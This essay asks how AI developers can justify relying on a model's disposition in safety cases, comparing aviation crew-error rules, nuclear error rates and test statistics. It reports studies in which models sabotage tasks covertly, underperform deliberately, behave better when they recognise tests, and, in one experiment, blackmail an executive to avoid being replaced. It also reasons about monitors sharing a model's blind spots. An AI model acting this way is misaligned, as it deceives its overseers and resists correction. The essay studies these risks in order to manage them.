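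This assessment resembles the qualitative judgement that aviation regulators make about crews, and it has the advantage of outside review, which Boeing's assumptions about pilots lacked. Its wording has the same weakness as the yes-or-no judgements in GAMA's method, because readers with very different probabilities in mind can all accept "very low". The wording also stayed nearly the same between the two models, so it is hard to tell how much the risk changed.

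#### The EU Code of Practice accepts words or numbers

The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models. It names "model propensities", defined as tendencies to behave in certain ways, as a source of systemic risk separate from capabilities. Examples include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to deceive, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, and collusion with other AI systems.

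Developers who sign the Code commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A developer could report a risk as "moderate", place it in a matrix as unlikely but high in impact, or give ranges for the probability in percent and the damage in euros. Anthropic's "very low" would count as a qualitative estimate.

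The Code also requires developers to define measurable levels of risk in advance, so that they can decide whether a model is acceptable. Developers must define these levels in terms of capabilities and may add propensities. They must therefore consider a model's disposition, but they do not have to set a threshold for it. This is a cautious choice, because it is easier to measure whether a model can solve a task than whether it would choose to do harm.

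### The case for numbers

Some researchers want developers to go further and calculate the risk. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero, Casheekar and colleagues (2025) propose a version of the method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use. An assessor systematically examines an AI system's potentially hazardous features, traces the steps by which each could harm society, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. This produces an estimate of absolute risk, with the assumptions and uncertainties written down.

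The main advantage is that developers would look for hazards beyond the ones they already test for, and others could compare the result with a limit. Critics could also see which step to challenge, because the chain of estimates is written down. But many of the inputs have to come from expert judgement, and one of the hardest to estimate is the chance that a model will choose to do something harmful.

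In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of the remaining risks. Aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures is a good example of the deterministic part. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for AI, but today's models give little basis for deterministic guarantees because their behaviour comes from training rather than an engineer's specification. They therefore call for new AI designs that developers can prove safe.

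*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) misapplies an aviation precedent in arguing for numerical AI risk thresholds. It says flight control software must meet a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour, but that figure applies to failure conditions of the aircraft, not to the software, so the example supports almost the opposite conclusion. The paper also says that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the DO-178 standard. This can be weak evidence of safety because, as MCAS shows, software that does exactly what its requirements specify can still bring down an aircraft.

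### Measuring a disposition

Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, and the results look much like human error rates. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research published one of the largest such studies, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). It looked for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. In one scenario, the model finds a document suggesting that it will not be deployed if it does too well in chemistry. The model can do the chemistry, so a poor score reflects what it tends to do.

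Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a set of written principles against covert action before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 scenarios deliberately unlike the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

The rate of 0.4 per cent, or one in 250, comes from scenarios that the researchers built to tempt the model. Such temptations would be far rarer in ordinary use, so the figure does not measure the rate of misconduct in service. The comparison before and after training is more informative because the scenarios were the same both times.

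The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, which is a serious complication even for the comparison. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered that reasoning so that the model treated the scenario as a test, and more common when they altered it so that the model treated the scenario as real. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models getting better at recognising tests.

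Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and acts covertly in 0.1 per cent of those, but in 3 per cent of the tests it takes to be real. The measured rate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.03 ≈ 0.004

or 0.4 per cent. If the same temptations arose in actual use and the model took all of them to be real, the rate would be 3 per cent, more than seven times higher. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 0.4 per cent more precise and bring it no closer to 3.

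Other experiments found larger differences. Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and instructed it to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that the situation was a test. The model's own statements determined the two groups, so the groups may also have differed in other ways. For example, the model might have had less reason to doubt the story in runs where it was already heading towards blackmail.

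Models are also fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human group. That was in mid-2025, and more capable models may well do better.

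Developers have started to interfere directly with models' ability to recognise tests. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test and reran some behavioural tests. Misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. A developer can use this experiment to estimate roughly how much test recognition makes its results look better, but only to the extent that the researchers found the right patterns. Suppressing those patterns may also change other things about the model.

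## Crew error rules or nuclear error rates as a model for AI dispositions

A developer whose safety case depends on a model's disposition could copy aircraft certification, which assigns no probability to crew error, or nuclear power, where analysts estimate one. Writers who compare AI systems with pilots have mostly looked instead at how pilots are licensed and checked.

### Licensing an AI system like a pilot

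In *To Certify or Qualify AI*, Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber (2025) contrast the approval of aircraft with the qualification of pilots. An aircraft's certificate stays valid as long as the owner maintains the aircraft, and only a major alteration needs new approval. Pilots take tests every year because nobody can tell objectively whether a pilot has changed. Engineers try to test an aircraft in every environment where it may operate, but an examiner can only sample the endless situations a pilot might face. Krueger and colleagues ask which treatment suits an AI system, or whether it needs a mixture. A general-purpose model is like a pilot in the range of situations it faces, but changes to its weights are easier to detect, as with changes to an aircraft. A developer can check for them by comparing two files, though the same weights may behave differently with new tools or instructions.

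Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, proposed licences that cover only certain missions and conditions. A reconnaissance drone that plans its own route might first get a licence to fly in light winds over flat ground. Later licences would allow either strong winds or obstacles, but not both, and a general licence would come last. Testers would compare the drone's behaviour with an independent model of correct behaviour. Monitoring would continue in service, and a drone that kept learning would need periodic recertification. Tate and colleagues describe a licence as giving enough assurance for a particular purpose, but not proof.

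In the NASA-funded study *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) took a similar position on software that would replace one of an airliner's two pilots. They wanted the software "checked out" much as a human pilot is, including in situations where the manual is not enough. They preferred graded scores to pass or fail, and suggested comparing the software's scores with those of human pilots in the same simulator.

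Staged licences would suit AI developers, who could let a model edit internal tools before giving it access to a payment system. But these proposals are mainly about testing competence. A check flight shows what a candidate can do while an examiner watches, but airline observers recorded pilots who had presumably passed their checks deliberately departing from procedure on about half of flights.

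The blog post *a driver test for self driving cars* (2016) argues that a driving test does not show maturity, such as the sense to recognise that something is wrong, so American states also set a minimum age for drivers. Age is useful evidence because people know roughly what sixteen-year-olds are like. Nobody has that background knowledge about a new model, so an examiner can infer less from the same performance.

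In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (2026), Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues suggest that familiar licensing routines may build trust better than technical checklists. That may well be true, but that trust would be a disadvantage if the routine reassured people about a disposition the exam had not tested.

### The argument from crew error

Licensing decides who may operate. The treatment of crew error in safety assessments suggests a different argument, about what a developer has to prove:

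1. An AI system's behaviour depends on the situation, so no single rate describes it.
2. Nobody has a validated method for estimating how often it will choose to do harm in service.
3. An invented number would mislead the people who rely on it.
4. Design, training and monitoring can still justify relying on the system.
5. Therefore a developer may rely on the system's disposition without giving a probability.

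Error rates can be estimated even when they depend on the situation. A pump's failure rate varies with temperature and load, and nuclear analysts adjust human error probabilities for stress and poor instructions. The harder problem for AI is that people keep finding new uses for a model after its release, so nobody knows how often each situation will arise.

No validated method exists today. European air traffic control also lacked one for its controllers when its safety cases first had to quantify risk, and researchers then developed one. If a regulator permanently accepts this lack as an excuse, developers have little reason to look for a method.

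Work in industrial safety supports the argument that risk numbers can mislead. Drawing on twenty years of studying risk calculations, Miller (2018) argues in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* that predicting risk, as opposed to compiling statistics, distorts understanding and takes effort away from well-reasoned arguments. But how much a number misleads depends on how it is presented. A range that spans four orders of magnitude makes the ignorance obvious, while a description such as "very low" can hide it.

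The argument depends mostly on the claim that design, training and monitoring are enough. Decades of flying support that claim for pilots, but AI developers use the same words for methods that are a few years old and that they have tested mostly in artificial scenarios. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion only allows a developer to leave the probability unstated. It does not allow the developer to treat the probability as zero, as aviation does when it grants crew credit.

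### Three practices behind the word "qualitative"

The term "qualitative" covers three independent practices in aviation's treatment of crews. Regulators refuse to put a number on crew error, they give full credit to a crew response that assessors have judged satisfactory, and they require cockpits that tolerate mistakes.

The refusal to put a number on crew error applies only partly to AI. A developer cannot honestly predict that a model will sabotage its work once in 40 million tasks. But it can use its tests to report an upper bound on the rate, or calculate how low the rate must be for the safety case to hold. Neither figure is a prediction, so the objection to invented numbers does not apply.

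Giving full credit for correct crew responses is a poor model for AI dispositions. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticises the practice even for human crews. Her paper *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019) points out the irony that risk assessments assume crews will behave correctly, and then investigators blame accidents on crews that did not. Her example is an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. Its official risk assessment dismissed several failures as improbable, but her group found realistic and fairly likely ways for each to happen, as well as situations in which the crew would not respond properly. The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of the same assumption in an airliner.

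Crew credit depends on definite conditions under which a willing person will probably succeed, such as a clear warning, enough time and a manageable action. Nobody has a comparable list of conditions under which an AI system will be willing, so an assessor who gave a model full credit would have much less to check.

Tolerance of error transfers best to AI, because it requires no estimate of how often errors occur. A company can have a coding model work on a copy of its software, keep every change reversible, and have a person decide whether to release the result. Some of aviation's techniques will need replacing, though. An "undo" function helps a pilot who notices a mistake, but it won't help with a flaw that a model has hidden, so protection against a bad disposition has to work without the model's cooperation.

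### Objections to the precedent

#### Good faith

The cockpit design rules let manufacturers assume that pilots act in good faith, but a safety case about an AI's disposition has to establish that the AI does. The FAA's guidance on system failures also leaves out intent. The FAA tells analysts to account for external events such as gusts, bird strikes and baggage fires, but its definition of external events excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. Aviation's safety calculations therefore offer no example of how to assess bad faith.

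A defender of the precedent could reply that much harmful AI behaviour will be closer to a pilot's shortcut than to sabotage. A model that deletes a failing test to finish a task resembles a crew that runs a checklist from memory, and the design rules do cover well-meant deliberate acts. Aviation has also acted against malice without estimating its frequency, by advising airlines to keep two people in the cockpit. This is a good defence of doing without an estimate of frequency, but it does not support giving a model credit for good intentions, because the two-person advice is meant for cases where one of the two has bad intentions.

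#### Service records

Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, asks why predictions of airliner reliability have usually turned out right, although tests and models cannot establish failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. He argues that regulators judge a new aircraft by how earlier ones performed and do not really rely on the tests. Once they are satisfied that the changes will do no harm, they expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old ones.

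This works only because manufacturers change designs slowly. Despite the commercial advantages, they put electronic flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used both for decades. They also learn from each accident. In 1954, two Comet airliners broke up after fatigue cracks formed at the corners of openings in their cabins, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed. Manufacturers have rounded aircraft windows since then.

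Downer uses Concorde to show what happens without that continuity. It was a radically new design, and only 14 entered airline service, making about 50,000 flights in all. Concorde's record was perfect until one crashed in 2000, and that crash made it roughly ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners.

Downer writes about machines, but his explanation also applies to crews. Pilots have changed little and move between similar cockpits, so judgements about what a crew can manage are based on a long record. Those judgements failed with MCAS, a new function that most pilots had never heard of. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models within months and compete on how much the new ones differ from the old.

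The best reply is that AI systems gain experience much faster. A model that performs a million tasks a day completes 90 million in three months. *A Systematic Approach to Developing Paths Towards Airborne Vehicle Autonomy* (Vajda and Maris, 2021) explains that new kinds of aircraft need a service history to get approval but need extensive use to build one. Early use in low-risk work could ease this problem for AI systems.

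But a service record is reliable only to the extent that failures are detected. Plane crashes are hard to miss, whereas a software flaw may go unnoticed for years. A good record in low-risk work is also weak evidence that a model won't misbehave when the stakes are high.

#### Copies with the same faults

Redundancy protects against failures only to the extent that they are independent. On 24 June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 within minutes. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that ambiguities in the logic of redundancy make regulators' predictions about it imperfect.

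A simple calculation shows what is at stake when an AI system checks work. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a researcher who finds 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant that finds 70 per cent. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

or 6 per cent. If the assistant misses everything that the researcher misses, the figure stays at 20 per cent and the assistant adds nothing. Two copies of one model are likely to be nearer to that second case, since they have the same weights and the same blind spots. Two pilots with the same training and the same instruments are still two different people.

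Shared faults also make an average rate misleading. If an unusual phrase triggers a harmful behaviour, the average may be tiny until the phrase appears in the news and reaches thousands of copies of the model at about the same time.

Shared software does have one advantage over human pilots, who must each learn the same lesson separately. Vertical's *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* argues that software will not repeat a mistake once it has been fixed, provided regulators can certify the update efficiently. This is more convincing for conventional code than for a trained model, because further training to remove one behaviour can alter others, which in effect creates a new model to test. The fix also depends on someone noticing the mistake.

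#### Claims that nobody can refute

A numerical claim about how often an AI acts harmfully is easier to disprove than a claim that the rate is "very low", because it is hard to say what finding would contradict "very low". If a developer claims no more than one harmful act in 10,000 tasks and an auditor finds five in a random sample of 10,000, that is strong evidence against the claim. If the claim were true, a sample that size would contain five or more harmful acts less than 1 per cent of the time.

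However, the problem is vagueness, and a claim in words can be precise. Boeing assumed, without giving a probability, that pilots would retrim within about four seconds, and flight recorder data contradicted this. If a developer claimed that its model never edits the log of its own actions, a single counterexample would refute the claim. Such claims are easier to refute than rates, which is also why a cautious developer may avoid them.

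### The case for nuclear-style rates

Nuclear analysts have to write down every step at which a person could fail and estimate how likely each failure is. Even when the estimates are poor, this exposes assumptions, shows which steps matter most, and lets a reviewer change one figure to see how the result changes.

Suppose a company lets a model make a million code changes a year. The probability that it plants a harmful flaw in any one change is *a*, which nobody knows. An automated check misses one planted flaw in ten, and a human reviewer misses one in five of those that remain. (All these figures are invented.) The expected number of flaws that reach customers each year is

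1,000,000 × *a* × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20,000 × *a*

If the company will accept one such flaw per century, or 0.01 a year, *a* can be no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million. The company now knows how good the model's disposition has to be, though it has not estimated how good it is. It can then check whether its evidence comes close to showing that *a* is this low.

The formula also shows which safeguard reduces the risk more. Losing the human reviewer would multiply the risk by five, and losing the automated check would multiply it by ten, whatever the value of *a*. If the check is a copy of the same model and misses the flaws they share, it provides no protection against them, and *a* must be below one in 20 million. Readers could easily miss this problem in a verbal argument that listed "automated checking and human review".

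*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) used this sort of analysis for an industrial plant where people and AI share control. It took human error probabilities from data compiled for the nuclear industry, and AI failure probabilities from equipment records and expert judgement. The probability for one human factor ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent, and for one AI factor from 2.7 to 5.6 per cent. Running the model with all the low values and then all the high ones gave a best and a worst case. The paper found that human participation was an important way to compensate for AI failures. All the AI failures in the model are malfunctions, so it does not cover a system that could do the right thing but does something else.

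Extending the method to AI dispositions would be difficult. Simon French, a risk analyst, recalls that human reliability analysis began by treating people like any other component. This approach had some success because people are fairly alike. An error rate for misreading a dial at one power station can apply at another, and stress affects most operators in broadly similar ways. But a table of error rates for one AI model might not apply to its successor, and researchers have no established list of the conditions that make a model more likely to misbehave.

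#### Leveson's criticism

Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, rejects probabilistic risk assessment for software and for human error in complex systems. She objects that it treats accidents as chains of component failures and assumes the failures are independent. She also cites two evaluations, from the 1980s and 2002, in which results varied by three to four orders of magnitude. In the coding example, an error of three orders of magnitude would mean ten flaws a year instead of one per century.

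She adds that every accident she has seen had a risk assessment showing that it could not happen. But someone who studies accidents mostly sees the cases in which the assessment failed, and judging the method fairly would require counting the systems that ran without accidents too. The variation between analysts is a more serious problem. It means that a calculated rate cannot show that a system meets an absolute limit, but it matters less for comparisons within one analysis, such as the tenfold effect of losing the automated check.

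Leveson would treat safety as a control problem instead. In one of her examples, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw, and its software, which prevents thrust reversal in the air, wrongly registered that the aircraft was still flying. The software worked as specified and blocked the pilots' correct command for reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. An analyst using her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for commands that would be dangerous if omitted, given wrongly, mistimed or held for the wrong duration, then asks why a person or computer might do that and adds constraints to prevent it.

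An analyst could use the method on an AI system without knowing its disposition, since a bad disposition is one more reason the system might issue a dangerous command. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, consider the standard aircraft process limited for modern complex systems. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, agrees that engineers need something better than the traditional methods, but is wary of generalising from a comparison based on rerunning a single worked example.

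### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and the model does nothing harmful in any of them. If the true probability of a harmful act is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

For *p* = 0.001, that comes to about 5 per cent, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about one in 1,000. In general, the 95 per cent upper bound after *n* tests without a failure is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

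If the model then performs a million tasks a day, a rate of one in 1,000 means 1,000 harmful acts a day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one harmful act a day would take three million clean tests, and supporting the one-in-two-million rate in the coding example would take six million.

The tests must also be independent. If the developer wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one 100 times, all the runs of a scenario might turn out the same way. The evidence could then be worth little more than 30 tests, which would give a bound of about one in ten.

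Even with perfect independence, the bound applies to actual use only if the tests resemble it. Downer calls this the problem of relevance, and it affects all engineering tests. To find out whether a jet engine can survive a bird strike, testers fire freshly killed birds into it rather than thawed ones, which lose moisture. Experts still argue about the type, number and speed of the birds. AI tests have a further difficulty because some models can often tell a test from real use, whereas an engine cannot react to being tested.

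Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and takes all actual use to be real. Only the tests it fails to recognise then provide evidence:

| Share of the 3,000 tests that the model recognises | Tests that provide evidence | Upper bound on the rate in use | Harmful acts a day within that bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | About 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
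| 90% | 300 | About 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 30 | About 1 in 10 | About 100,000 |
| All | 0 | None | No limit |

The 3,000 results look the same in every row, so the developer cannot use them to tell which row applies. Replaying tasks from real use would make the tests more realistic, but it would seldom include the rare temptations that matter most.

This problem is no reason to prefer aviation's approach, because an expert who judges a model trustworthy after watching it behave well in 50 scenarios relies on the same tainted evidence as the statistician but has less of it.

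### Treating a disposition like a software mistake

Regulators also leave software mistakes out of the probability calculation, and a disposition is more like a software mistake than a crew error. Training puts it into the model before release, every copy has it, and it shows only when some input triggers it. Following the example of development assurance, a developer could commit to stricter control of training data, more independent review and more thorough tests for a model that will have access to dangerous systems.

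Nobody yet knows which steps would be enough. With ordinary software, engineers can check that their tests exercise all the code, but Alves and colleagues observe that exercising every part of a neural network may reveal little about whether it has learned the right things. In *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to an FAA meeting, Neogi (2024) said that the risks of machine learning were unmanageable because appropriate assurance could not be established.

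A rigorous process also cannot make up for a bad requirement. Leveson attributes almost all accidents involving software to flawed requirements, often to things the engineers left out. A developer can write the requirement "The model must be honest", but the model learns from examples and scores that stand in for honesty. Developers might follow every rule of the training process and still reward answers that only look honest to the person scoring them.

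### Assuming that the disposition fails

An aircraft designer must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. A developer could likewise assume that a model's disposition can fail, and ask what would remain safe if the model tried to do harm.

For the coding model, the company would first list everything the model can read, change or send, and the worst it could do with each. It would then look for barriers that work without the model's cooperation. Suppose the model can change payment software, and the company relies on automated tests and a human reviewer. If the model wrote the tests, they do not count as a barrier. A second copy of the model that inspects the code would not count either, because the company cannot show that the two copies would fail independently. The only remaining barrier is the human reviewer, who misses one planted flaw in five. The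 company can add another barrier or deny the model access to payment software.

This approach replaces a rate that nobody can measure with a measurable one, the rate at which reviewers miss planted flaws. The company can estimate it by having its own engineers plant flaws and counting how many the reviewers miss. The estimate will be too low if the model hides flaws better than the engineers do, so the company would need to repeat the exercise as models improve.

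*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) supports the general idea with an argument from Leveson's work that safety is a property of the whole system, while reliability is a property of a component. A well-designed system can stay safe when an AI component gives unreliable output, and the paper cites AI weather prediction in aviation as an example. Deliberate harm is harder to guard against than unreliable output, however, because an AI that intends harm can look for gaps in the safeguards.

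The approach is hardest to apply where stopping the AI system is dangerous. An ordinary autopilot disconnects when its sensors disagree, and the pilots take over. Alves and colleagues argue that a system replacing one of the pilots would have to "never give up", since the remaining pilot might be fighting a fire. They give the example of United Airlines Flight 232, whose crew steered with the engines after the aircraft lost all its hydraulics in 1989. An AI system could attempt the same, but nobody could certify in advance that the attempt would be safe. If such a system had a bad disposition, the aircraft might have no other protection. By contrast, a company can usually stop a coding model and let the work wait, so it has less reason to depend on the model's disposition.
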